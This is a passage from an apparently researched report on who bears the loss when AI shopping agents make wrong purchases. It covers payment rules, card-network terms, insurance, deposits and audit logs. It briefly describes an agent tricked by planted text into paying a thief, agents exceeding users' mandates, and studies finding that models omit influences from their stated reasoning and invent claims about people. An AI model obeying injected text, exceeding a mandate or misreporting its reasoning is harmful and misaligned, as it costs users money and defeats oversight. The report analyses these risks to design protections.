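The third point concerns the planted text in Case 4. If a thief steals a card number and uses it, the payment is unauthorized. Here the thief never gets the number, but tricks an agent that has permission to pay. A bank might compare this to a scam in which customers send the money themselves, which Regulation E generally doesn't cover, but the traveller could reply that they made no decision.

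In August 2025 the CFPB asked for comments on who may represent a consumer in obtaining financial data, and whether that representative should owe the consumer a fiduciary duty. FBT Gibbons points out that an answer would affect which AI companies can access accounts, but wouldn't determine who pays for a mistaken purchase.

A New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). This is an official's opinion and not yet a rule.

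### Unauthorized payments in the European Union and Britain

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with their bank. If the payer disputes a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly, and a record that someone used the card is not always enough to prove consent. If the payment was unauthorized, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Britain kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU, with a limit of £35.

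This puts more of the burden of proof on the bank, but it may not change the result in Case 2. If the traveller agreed with the bank that using a certain token counts as consent, the payment was authorized even though the agent broke the traveller's rule about refunds. If the traveller gave the agent a banking password, the bank might call that gross negligence. The existing rules leave it to courts to decide whether sharing a password with a well-known agent, as opposed to a stranger, is negligent.

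Another European rule fits delegated shopping rather well. A payer has eight weeks to request a refund of a payment made through the seller, such as a card payment, if the authorization did not specify the exact amount and the amount was higher than the payer could reasonably have expected. A European user might use this rule to contest the filter bought at twice the price, unless they had approved the exact total. The rule would not help the Lisbon traveller, who expected to pay up to $600.

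EU law also requires strong customer authentication for most online payments, which means two separate proofs of identity, tied to a specific amount and payee. This is easy if the user approves each purchase. It is much harder if the user sets a spending limit and lets the agent buy later, because the seller and price are not yet known. TinyFish reports that Visa's passkeys met the requirement in live agent purchases in Europe in July 2026, with more than 30 issuing banks but only four merchants.

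British credit-card users have a further right under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974. If an item costs more than £100 but no more than £30,000, the card company is liable together with the seller for the seller's misrepresentation or breach of contract. In Case 3, a British traveller could claim the fare from the card company because the airline's agent gave a false answer. Section 75 doesn't cover mistakes by the traveller's own agent, and a claim can fail if an intermediary took the payment instead of the airline.

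Lawmakers have not yet adapted these rules to agents. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, was still "considering whether change or development of regulation is needed" (quoted in Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent*, 2026). The EU agreed on new payment rules in November 2025, but they don't apply yet and mostly concern other problems, such as bank-transfer scams.

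The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, deals with shopping agents directly. As Chargeflow describes it, users would choose at the start whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet certain limits, or none. The proposal doesn't say who pays for a mistake, but a record of the user's choice could be useful evidence of what they had allowed.

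### Visa's rules on agents

Visa has the most explicit rules. It released them on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). This summary relies on Chargeflow's account of section 4.1.23 in the 24 October 2026 edition.

| Rule | What it requires | Effect on the Lisbon traveller |
|---|---|---|
| **4.1.23.3, before payment** | The cardholder's consent and an identity check; instructions must have an expiry date | An old instruction can't authorize purchases forever |
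| **4.1.23.4, processing** | The agent buys only within the cardholder's criteria and uses the token issued for it | The provider breaks this rule in Case 2 if "refundable only" was among the criteria |
| **4.1.23.8, after payment** | An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days from processing | For a June flight booked on 1 January, the duty ends on 1 May |
| **4.1.23.9, repeat purchases** | Consent to repeat orders lasts until the cardholder changes or cancels it, or it expires | Irrelevant to a single trip |
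| **4.1.23.10, responsibility** | The cardholder is responsible for any action of the registered agent provider | The traveller answers for the forbidden fare |
| **4.1.23.11, disqualification** | Visa may remove a provider from the programme | Other users may benefit, but the traveller gets no refund |

Under Rules 4.1.23.4 and 4.1.23.10, the provider must keep to the traveller's criteria, but if it doesn't, the traveller is still responsible, in wording TinyFish quotes, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Visa can punish the provider by removing it, which may help prevent breaches but doesn't compensate the traveller.

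Visa's rules bind the banks in its network and not cardholders directly, so a bank would need to put this responsibility into its own card agreement. That agreement still couldn't remove a consumer's rights under Regulation E or Z. Chargeflow adds that Visa created no separate dispute procedure for agents and has not explained how a bank should weigh the responsibility rule. An issuer could treat the rule as decisive against a fraud claim, but it has little bearing on a claim that a seller failed to deliver.

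Visa also promises cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorized charges. Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a vendor's newsletter, reports that Visa has confirmed this promise for purchases by agents. This seems to contradict rule 4.1.23.10. Both can hold if the promise protects people against a stranger's agent that uses a stolen card, while the rule covers an agent the cardholder chose. On that reading, neither would provide a refund in Case 2.

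### Promises from other payment companies

American Express has gone furthest in the cardholder's favour. On 14 April 2026 it announced Agent Purchase Protection, which would cover charges caused by a registered agent's mistake. The cardholder must have authorized the agent, and the agent must have sent American Express the cardholder's authenticated intent, a verified record of what they wanted. The conditions in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* would work as follows:

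- The cardholder must first try to return the purchase, where a return is possible.
- The refund can include the full price and other reasonable charges that the cardholder incurred directly because of the mistake.
- American Express may refuse a claim if the intent was subjective or impossible to verify, such as "best" or "really nice".
- The protection is additional to ordinary disputes, but American Express can change or suspend it, and has yet to publish full terms.

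This comes close to the missing category for agents' mistakes. The traveller in Case 2 would have a strong claim if the recorded intent included the rule about non-refundable fares. The traveller in Case 1 would probably get nothing, because nobody recorded a minimum connection time. A traveller who wrote "at least two hours between flights" would be in a much better position than one who wrote "a comfortable connection".

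American Express can make this promise alone because it is both the network and the card issuer, while Visa and Mastercard would need thousands of banks to agree. In the announcement, American Express doesn't say whether it will absorb the cost or pass it to merchants, so a shop could bear the loss even if it sold exactly what the agent ordered.

Mastercard has programmes for registering agents and giving them tokens, but its public processing rules don't mention AI agents. FBT Gibbons explains that the rules divide payments into those where the cardholder takes part at the time of purchase and those where the merchant charges a stored card under an earlier agreement, as with a subscription. If an agent buys a ticket from an airline the traveller has never used, the payment fits neither kind, because the traveller is absent and has no earlier agreement with the airline. A bank handling a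 dispute over such a payment must therefore reason from rules for other situations.

PayPal's standard American terms also predate shopping agents. They cover items that never arrive or differ significantly from the description, and the buyer has 180 days from payment to open a dispute. A buyer who gives someone else their login is responsible for what that person buys. The terms exclude gift cards and other stored value, so the traveller in Case 4 could be unprotected if the voucher counts as stored value.

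ChatGPT Wallet relies on the protections of the card used to pay. According to Chargeflow's summary of Wallet's terms, OpenAI is not the merchant and neither decides nor pays for refunds and chargebacks unless the law requires it. OpenAI may share its records of a purchase. The user's approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details shown on the screen, and Wallet must ask for approval again if a key detail changes.

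These terms protect users well against purchases they never saw, but less well if they approve a misleading summary, such as "Lisbon, 5 June, $590" for a ticket with a forty-minute connection. The approval is then strong evidence for the merchant, and OpenAI has not agreed to pay. OpenAI should reconsider whether to pay if it later lets users set limits instead of approving each purchase, because the agent will then make decisions that users now make.

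| Company | Agent breaks a recorded instruction | Agent chooses badly within the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Visa** | The cardholder is responsible, though ordinary disputes remain open | The same |
| **American Express** | A planned refund, if the agent is registered and the intent is verifiable | Probably no refund |
| **Mastercard** | No published rule for agents; ordinary categories apply | The same |
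| **PayPal** | No cover unless the seller also failed to deliver or misdescribed the item | The same |
| **ChatGPT Wallet** | Asks again if a key detail changes; otherwise the card's own protection | The card's own protection, if any |

JPMorgan Chase now blocks AI agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers have given the agents their card details, as PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported on 13 November. On 24 November, PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Wells Fargo had instead told customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money. JPMorgan's approach probably protects customers better, since it stops the riskiest kind of payment before any money moves.

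### Stablecoin payments and x402

Instead of paying by card, an agent can use stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep the same value as an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase created x402, a protocol that lets software pay with stablecoins on the web. When the agent requests something from a website, the site replies with a price and the code 402, which was reserved long ago for "payment required". The agent signs a payment, the money moves almost at once, and the site delivers what the agent requested.

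This is convenient for an agent that buys a single weather report for a fraction of a cent, where a dispute would cost far more than the purchase, but it is a poor way to buy a $600 flight. x402 has no chargeback, so if the agent in Case 4 had used it to pay for the voucher, the traveller would have to ask the thief for a refund. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but FBT Gibbons notes that most do so only when a court or the police ask.

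The US GENIUS Act of July 2025 regulates the reserves behind stablecoins and holders' right to redeem them, but gives buyers no right to dispute a purchase. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in January 2025 to apply Regulation E to some stablecoin payments, but withdrew the proposal that May.

A market operator could add the missing protection by holding the money until delivery or by requiring sellers to accept certain refunds. Without such terms, an agent should not be free to choose the payment method. It might save a small fee by picking stablecoins but lose the user's right to a chargeback.

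### What disputes do to a merchant

A merchant cares about the number of disputes as well as the money it loses on each one, because card networks watch the share of sales that customers dispute. Suppose agents place 15% of a shop's orders, customers dispute 4% of those, and they dispute 0.5% of the rest. The blended rate is

0.15 × 4% + 0.85 × 0.5% = 0.6% + 0.425% = **1.025%**.

If the shop has 200,000 orders a month, it gets 1,200 disputes over agent orders and 850 over the others. Agents place fewer than one in six orders but cause 59% of the disputes, and the shop's dispute rate is about twice what it would be without agent orders.

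Since 1 April 2026, Visa's usual threshold for merchants in the United States, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region has been 1.5% of payments, with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month. The shop's 2,050 disputes alone meet the minimum count but not the percentage. Visa adds fraud reports to disputes, so one bad order may count twice. If half of the disputes also produced a fraud report and no exclusion applied, the shop would have 3,075 cases and exceed the threshold at 1.54%. Mastercard's first tier also starts at 1.5%, with at least 100 chargebacks, but Mastercard compares a month's chargebacks with the previous month's payments.

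A merchant that exceeds the chargeback threshold may face penalties, and its payment provider may drop it. Insurance against chargebacks doesn't prevent this, since disputes still count toward the threshold when someone else reimburses the merchant. A merchant near the threshold has good reason to refund complaints before they become chargebacks, or to stop accepting orders from agents.

The direct cost could be high too. At Forter's average of $218 per agent order, a 4% dispute rate would cost a shop an average of $8.72 per order if it lost every dispute and never got the goods back. A shop that keeps 10% of the price as profit earns $21.80 on such an order, so disputes would take 40% of that profit.

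The 4% is an assumption, and Chargeflow found no public figure for how often people dispute agents' purchases. The effect on an average shop is still negligible because agents place so few orders. It will matter first to shops that attract many agents. A small shop can reach a dangerous dispute rate after a few dozen bad orders, even if it has too few cases to trigger a network's programme.

### Who should bear the loss

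**The user** chose the agent, wrote the instruction and gets the benefit. Making users pay discourages careless instructions and false claims that an agent misbehaved. That is fair when someone asks for a cheap flight and dislikes the one the agent found, but it is hard to justify in Case 2, where the traveller gave a clear instruction and could have done little more except book the flight personally.

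The case for charging **the merchant** is mainly practical. Payment systems can already take money back from merchants, and an airline that hears about a mistake early can often resell the seat and recover much of the refund. Merchants should pay when they misdescribe what they sell. But if they also pay for other companies' mistakes, more of them will block agents, as United has. Goodwin adds that large merchants can use contracts to pass this risk to agent providers, while small ones usually lack the bargaining power.

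The issuing bank can spread losses over millions of customers and is good at spotting stolen cards, so it should refund the user quickly and bear fraud losses on payments it approved. It knows much less about whether a flight the agent booked suited the traveller. If banks had to pay for every bad choice an agent made, they would probably follow JPMorgan and refuse more agent payments.

**The agent provider** decides how the agent interprets instructions, holds the best record of what happened, and can usually prevent mistakes at the lowest cost. Yet it is the only company that today's card rules never require to pay. Providers can object that users will write vague instructions and then complain about the result. American Express's condition that the intent be verifiable is a reasonable answer, because it limits refunds to cases where somebody can check the instructions.

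The most sensible arrangement would be a new dispute category for purchases outside the mandate. The issuing bank would credit the user, as it does now, and then recover the money from the provider instead of the merchant. A provider that couldn't produce the mandate would lose the dispute. The user would remain responsible for purchases within the mandate, unless the seller had misdescribed something. Visa could introduce this without a new law, since it already registers providers and can remove those that refuse to pay.

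Such a rule would apply only to registered providers, but most agent orders still go through stores' ordinary pages, where an agent can pay with a plain card number. Networks and banks would have to push those agents towards registered tokens, for example by blocking shared card details, as JPMorgan does.

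## Making sure the liable party can pay

Making the agent provider liable for purchases outside the mandate achieves little if the provider has no money or can't be found. Victims go uncompensated, and the provider has less reason to be careful.

### The judgment-proof problem

A party is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full amount a court orders it to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that such a party treats a loss larger than its assets as if it equaled its assets.

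Suppose a provider has $2 million in assets, and each year there is a 1% chance that its agent causes losses of $50 million. One faulty update to a popular agent could cause losses that large if it led the agent to buy about 83,000 wrong tickets at $600 each. The expected harm is 1% × $50 million = $500,000 a year. But the provider can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only 1% × $2 million = $20,000 a year.

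Better testing that cost $100,000 a year and halved the risk would prevent $250,000 in expected harm but save the provider only $10,000. A provider that considered only its own money would skip it. It might also launch an agent whose expected harm exceeds its benefits. It would have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because full cover at a fair price would cost $500,000, and 96% of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

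The problem is somewhat milder under negligence than under strict liability. If the testing cost $15,000 and counted as reasonable care, a provider liable only for negligence would pay for it, because testing would eliminate its entire $20,000 expected loss. Under strict liability, the same testing would reduce that loss by only $10,000, so the provider would skip it. This is a disadvantage of applying strict liability to poorly funded providers, although under negligence the victims of a careful provider would receive nothing.

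An operator may have plenty of money but be anonymous, or based in a country whose courts won't enforce the judgment. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish insolvent defendants from these "disappearing" ones, which earlier writers had often treated as the same. The effect on incentives can be identical. On a $500,000 claim, a provider with $50 million whose victims have a 4% chance of collecting expects to lose $20,000, as does a provider that is certain to be held liable but has only $20,000. But victims need a provider that they can collect from and that has enough money, so fixing one problem doesn't fix the other.

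### Five ways to secure payment

| Remedy | How it works | Who prices the risk | Effect on small firms | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compulsory insurance** | A provider needs a policy of a set size before its agent may trade | The insurer | They pay for most of the harm they risk causing, and some can't get cover | The insurer can't tell careful providers from careless ones, or excludes the main risks |
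| **Deposit or stake** | The operator locks up money that a court or market operator can use to pay victims | Whoever sets the size of the deposit | It ties up cash they need | The deposit is too small for a rare, large loss |
| **Compensation fund** | Providers pay a levy, and the fund pays victims who can't collect elsewhere | Nobody, if the levy is flat | A levy on each sale is affordable | Careful providers subsidise careless ones, and one disaster can empty the fund |
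| **Registration** | Sellers and card networks accept only agents with a named legal owner | Nobody | Cheap | The named owner is a company with no assets |
| **Platform liability** | The marketplace or network that admitted the agent pays if the provider can't | The platform, through its fees and conditions | They may face high fees or exclusion | The platform can't observe the provider's care, or it favours large firms |

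Compulsory insurance gives the provider in the example a reason to test its agent if the insurer can check the results. Testing would cost $100,000 and lower the premium from $500,000 to $250,000. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same whether or not the provider tests, so a fully insured provider gains nothing from testing. In Shavell's model, firms in that position take no care at all. Lawmakers should therefore not require insurance for market agents until insurers can measure how safe an agent is.

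A deposit avoids this difficulty because the operator's own money is at risk. But the deposit would have to be $50 million to give the provider the right incentive, which would shut out firms that could easily pay the $500,000 expected harm. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that, for this reason, the best asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm.

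Deposits are much better suited to ordinary refunds. A provider that handles 10,000 purchases a month at Forter's average of $218 and gets 0.5% of them wrong owes about $10,900 a month. A $33,000 deposit would cover three months of refunds if the provider suddenly closed.

Some writers would put such deposits on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes that agents stake tokens and lose some of them for misconduct. The tokens would come from a project run by Ruan's own foundation, and their value could collapse just when victims need the money. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) accepts that agents start with no assets and suggests that they stake their reputations instead. Losing a good reputation might deter an operator, but it wouldn't compensate victims.

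Compensation funds exist for road accidents. Shavell mentions one in New Jersey that used contributions from car insurers to pay victims when the driver couldn't. A similar fund for AI agents would start small. A 1% levy on the $20 million in agent orders that Stripe reported between Black Friday and Cyber Monday would raise $200,000, enough to pay about 900 refunds of average size.

Passing liability up to the platform may be the quickest remedy to introduce. The card system already does something similar when a merchant closes and the merchant's bank has to cover the chargebacks. A card network could see which providers cause the most disputes and demand larger deposits from them. But Shavell notes research suggesting that companies liable for others may reduce their capital to limit what they can lose. A platform might, for example, move its agent business into a subsidiary with little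 money.

Shavell also argues that requiring assets or insurance tends to do more harm than good when the people a firm might harm are its own customers, because their preference for safer products already gives the firm a reason to be careful. This argument could apply to a manufacturer that chooses a purchasing agent after months of testing. It is weak for consumers, who can't observe an agent's error rate and don't know how much money its provider has. It doesn't apply to strangers, such as the people whose documents Alice's agent exposed.

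For consumer purchases, it would be sensible to register every agent, require a deposit sized to its recent sales, and have the platform pay if the deposit runs out. Insurance would then mainly need to cover rare, large losses, which are the hardest to insure.

### Why one model error is hard to insure

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 100,000 people each buy one $600 ticket a year through the same agent, and each has a 1% chance of receiving a worthless one. An insurer can expect 1,000 claims a year, totaling $600,000. If the errors are independent, there will almost always be between 900 and 1,100 claims, so the insurer needs only a small reserve beyond its premiums.

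Now suppose all the errors come from a single fault in the model, which has a 1% chance of appearing in any year. Each buyer still faces a 1% risk, and the expected annual cost is still $600,000. But each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $60 million. It can't rely on saving $600,000 a year for a century to cover that loss, because the loss might come sooner.

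*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives a similar example from manufacturing, in which one badly adjusted AI inspection system passes a whole run of defective goods and produces thousands of identical claims. Insuring many agent providers may not spread the risk much, since several may use the same model.

Insurers can limit what they pay for a single event, but that leaves victims with the rest of the loss. Making the event smaller would be better. If a provider released each update to 5% of its users first and caught the fault before going further, the $60 million loss would shrink to $3 million. An insurer could make staged releases a condition of cover.

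### The insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary business policies used to cover many losses from AI because nothing in the policies excluded them, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies.

The broadest of Verisk's three general liability exclusions for generative AI removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, when they arise out of generative AI. The other two exclude parts of that list. The definition of generative AI quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any system that is trained on data and can create content, including text and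 code, so it clearly includes a market agent built on a language model.

These exclusions matter less for wrong purchases than they seem to, because general liability policies don't normally cover purely financial losses such as a wasted fare. Errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services, is more relevant. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for that kind of policy in 2025, which applies to almost any use or development of AI.

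Nobody seems to know how many insurers have adopted exclusions. A Verisk vice president who helped write the standard forms could not give a number in July 2026, and no leading court case had yet tested the wording. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers were still silent on AI. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), believes that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company sells evidence that insurers can use to price AI risks, so she stands to gain from the gap. Even so, a business would be unwise to assume that its old policy covers a new purchasing agent.

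Some insurers now sell cover for agents. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that Cowbell will offer American businesses a separate policy from 1 January 2027. It pays after an "AI Incident", such as when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or is manipulated. A manufacturer whose purchasing agent sent money to a fraudster, as in Case 4, could claim for funds it failed to recover. The policy may also cover claims by other people for discrimination, copyright or trademark infringement, bodily injury and property damage. That list does not include a customer's wasted fare, so an airline should check the wording before relying on such a policy for Case 3.

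Cowbell's Prime One policy, launched in April 2026, covers AI incidents and pays up to $10 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cowbell debuts Prime One cyber insurance with AI and quantum risk cover* (2026). The maximum payout would cover a fifth of the $50 million loss. Cowbell designed the policy for companies with annual revenue of $250 million to $1 billion, so the provider with $2 million in assets is probably far too small for it.

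The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, combines insurance with testing. Fortune (2025) described its plan to publish a standard, have auditors try to make agents fail, and set prices according to the results. If the tests are good, this solves Shavell's problem that insurers can't observe how careful their customers are. The standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get a policy based on the standard. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures.

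In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser is cautious about how much a certificate means. An applicant decides which agent to submit and chooses its own auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified unsafe agents. That is a fair answer if AIUC itself bears a substantial share of those losses.

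Another startup, Harbor, plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business's *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Monitoring would give an insurer far better information than a yearly questionnaire, but it would also reveal much of its customers' business.

There is still little data on claims. In a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals reported that their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Gallagher also found that AI-related lawsuits rose 137% from 2024 to 2025, but most concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination. Neither figure measures how often agents buy the wrong thing or what each mistake costs, which an insurer of market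 agents needs to know.

After a loss, it may be hard to establish what an agent did. In the article *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li blames thin records and the fact that an agent may act differently when given the same task twice. Insurers may also disagree about whose policy should pay if a business blames the agent's developer and the developer says the business set the agent up badly.

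### Giving agents legal personality or their own money

AI agents are not legal persons in any country, as Li notes, so a court can't order one to pay. Some writers would change this. Leibo and colleagues treat legal personhood as a set of rights and duties that lawmakers can grant separately. An agent could make contracts and face sanctions without having the right to vote, and without anyone having to decide whether it is conscious. It would also need a permanent identity through which courts could reach it, much as a company has a registered office. Ruan also wants agents to operate as legally identifiable businesses, and Xu wants them to hold money in their own digital wallets.

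The main objection is that this would shield the people behind the agent and make the judgment-proof problem much worse. Suppose the provider with $2 million set up its agent as a separate legal person, gave it $20,000 and withdrew the profits every night. If only the agent were liable, a 1% chance of a $50 million loss would mean an expected payout of just $200, a hundredth of what the provider faced before.

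Owners can already limit their losses in this way by forming a company, and courts sometimes make the shareholders pay anyway, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. But creating a company takes some paperwork, while an operator could create thousands of agents in an afternoon.

Seizing the agent itself would achieve little. Leibo and colleagues compare agents to ships, but seizing a ship works because it is valuable and its owner can't copy it. If a court seized an agent's software, the operator could start another copy within minutes. The agent's money would be worth seizing if the court could get access to the wallet before the operator emptied it.

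Giving an agent separate assets could still be useful if they add to the operator's liability instead of replacing it. A court could take the agent's money first and collect the rest from the operator. If the agent's owner has died or gone out of business, the agent's money may be all a court can collect, so marketplaces have good reason to refuse agents that have no living person or active company behind them.

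## Keeping records and monitoring agents

Even a provider with a large deposit won't pay until someone shows that its agent caused the loss, and companies' separate records may not be enough to show this. In the shirt example from Fortune, the shop has a record of the order, the provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

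### A log for one purchase

A good log of Case 3 might contain the following (the details are invented). The traveller books on 1 January, and the airline's agent wrongly describes the fare as refundable.

| Time | Entry | Who holds it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Agent 7731, software version 4.2, a named model version, the traveller's account | Provider | Which agent acted, and who can repair it? |
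| 09:01 | The signed mandate and the traveller's original words | Provider | What could the agent do without asking? |
| 09:02 | A call to a flight-search tool, with a copy of the 14 offers it returned | Provider | What information did the agent have? |
| 09:04 | Two rejected offers, one at $640 (over the limit) and one at $410 (no refund) | Provider | Did the agent pass over a better offer? |
| 09:05 | A question to the airline's agent about refunds, and the reply that the $580 fare is refundable | Provider and airline | Who supplied the false information? |
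| 09:05 | A check against the mandate, which the fare passes because of that reply; the agent never opens the written fare rules | Provider | Which checks did the agent make or skip? |
| 09:06 | No approval request, because the agent has recorded the fare as refundable | Provider | Did the traveller agree to this fare? |
| 09:06 | A $580 payment to the airline with a single-purchase token | Card network | Who received the money? |
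| 09:07 | A ticket whose conditions read "non-refundable" | Airline | What did the seller deliver? |
| 3 May | The traveller's refund request and the airline's refusal | Airline | When did the mistake come to light? |

An investigator could see from this log that the airline's agent gave a false answer and that the traveller's agent didn't check it. To find out why the answer was wrong, the investigator would need the airline's own records, including the fare rules it gave its agent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop of thirty experts, warns that the logs an overseer needs may belong to another company. Every company in the chain should therefore store the same transaction number and have a duty to produce its part of the records.

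Purchase logs also don't show what a company could have foreseen, so Hu and colleagues would record what information each party had, or should have had, before the harm. This means keeping test results, earlier complaints and warnings from suppliers. They judge foreseeability by what a reasonably informed company would have expected, so a provider can't escape responsibility by failing to test its agent or keep records.

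### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

If asked why it bought the ticket, the agent will give a fluent answer, but that answer may not match the process that led to the purchase. A language model produces the explanation in the same way it produces any other text.

Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence, but it can still leave out what influenced the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. That model is long out of date, but newer ones still make unsupported claims. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that arranged shared meals and trips for groups of people. In 58% of runs with teams of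 Claude Opus 5 agents, at least one agent made a claim about a person that had no support in the information available to it. Opus 5 judged which claims were unsupported, and the researchers did not compare its judgments with people's.

Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents that fill a gap with a plausible explanation, which other agents then treat as fact. After several rounds of summaries, only the conclusion remains. The log should therefore keep the original web page or message as well as the agent's summary of it.

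A better way to find out what caused a purchase is to run it again with one thing changed. Suppose an investigator replays Case 3 a hundred times with the airline's original answer, and the agent buys the ticket 96 times. With the answer changed to "not refundable", it buys the ticket 3 times. The false answer clearly affected the purchase, whatever reason the agent gives for buying. Investigators need many replays because an agent may act differently each time. They also need the same model version and saved copies of everything the agent read, so a provider that retires a model should keep it available for investigations.

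### Protecting the log and deciding who can read it

The provider writes most of the log and may have to pay because of it, so others need a way to detect changes. A common method uses a hash, a short code that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data gives a completely different code. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = H(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

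If the provider later rewrites the 09:05 entry, the hashes of that entry and every later one no longer match. The provider could recalculate them all to hide the change, so it should send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the card network, every few minutes. Hashes can't show that an entry was false when it was written, or that one was left out, so the airline's separate copy of the conversation is also useful.

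The law requires few of these records for shopping. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must serve purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists specific minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to activemind.legal's *Article 19*, and aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* gives the same minimum for deployers.

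The EU has postponed these duties. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not booking a flight. In the United States, the proposed AI AGENT Act would generally require agents with a user's authority to keep real-time records of what they do, according to Fortune.

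Six months would be too short for many trips anyway. A provider could delete the log of the 1 January booking on 1 July, only 19 days after the traveller's return flight. It would make more sense to start the period at delivery and to stop all deletion once someone complains. After that period, the provider could delete the browsing details but keep the mandate, the price and any messages about terms for as long as the user can sue. In England, that is usually six years for breach of contract.

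A long and detailed log is also a record of someone's private life. Jenkins and colleagues point out that the records which make a system accountable can themselves become a form of surveillance. They suggest layers of access, so that each person sees only what they need, and different retention periods for routine data and evidence. For the Lisbon purchase, this could work as follows:

- **The traveller** gets every entry about their own purchase, in plain language and without having to sue.
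- **The airline** gets its own agent's messages and the order, but not the traveller's $600 limit or the rival offers.
- **An independent investigator** gets the full log, including the provider's hidden instructions to the agent.

The provider may object that those instructions are a trade secret. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar objection in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A woman had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check and wanted to know why. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data. If the company believed that this would reveal trade secrets, it had to show them to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see. The ruling covers automated decisions with serious effects on a person, which may not include an agent buying the wrong ticket, but the procedure would work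 well for market agents too.

### Identifying an agent without naming its owner

A shop may recognise the company behind an agent without knowing which of that company's millions of agents placed the order. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every agent, including those created by other agents, a permanent digital identity in a central directory, tied to its owner's verified identity. In June 2026, China published seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, find each other, work together and use tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*).

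Identifying the owner to everyone has a cost, since a small firm may not want each supplier to know what else it buys. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese system, which they helped to build, that hides the owner until there is a legal reason to find out:

1. The Ministry of Public Security checks the owner's identity once. It then gives a second agency, the State Information Center, a reference number but no name.
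2. The Center links this number to the agent and issues a credential confirming that a verified person stands behind it.
3. The agent proves to a shop that it has such a credential. The shop keeps a record of the proof but never learns the owner's name.
4. To trace the agent, a legal authority must obtain the number from the Center and then the name from the ministry.

A thief who broke into only one agency's database couldn't match agents to names. But the state controls both agencies, and only the law stops them from combining their records. He and his colleagues accept that a design in which several parties must combine secret keys would be harder to abuse but also harder to run. Agents created by another agent can share its key, so a trace may not show which of them acted. The system also doesn't stop someone from paying a penniless stranger to register as the owner.

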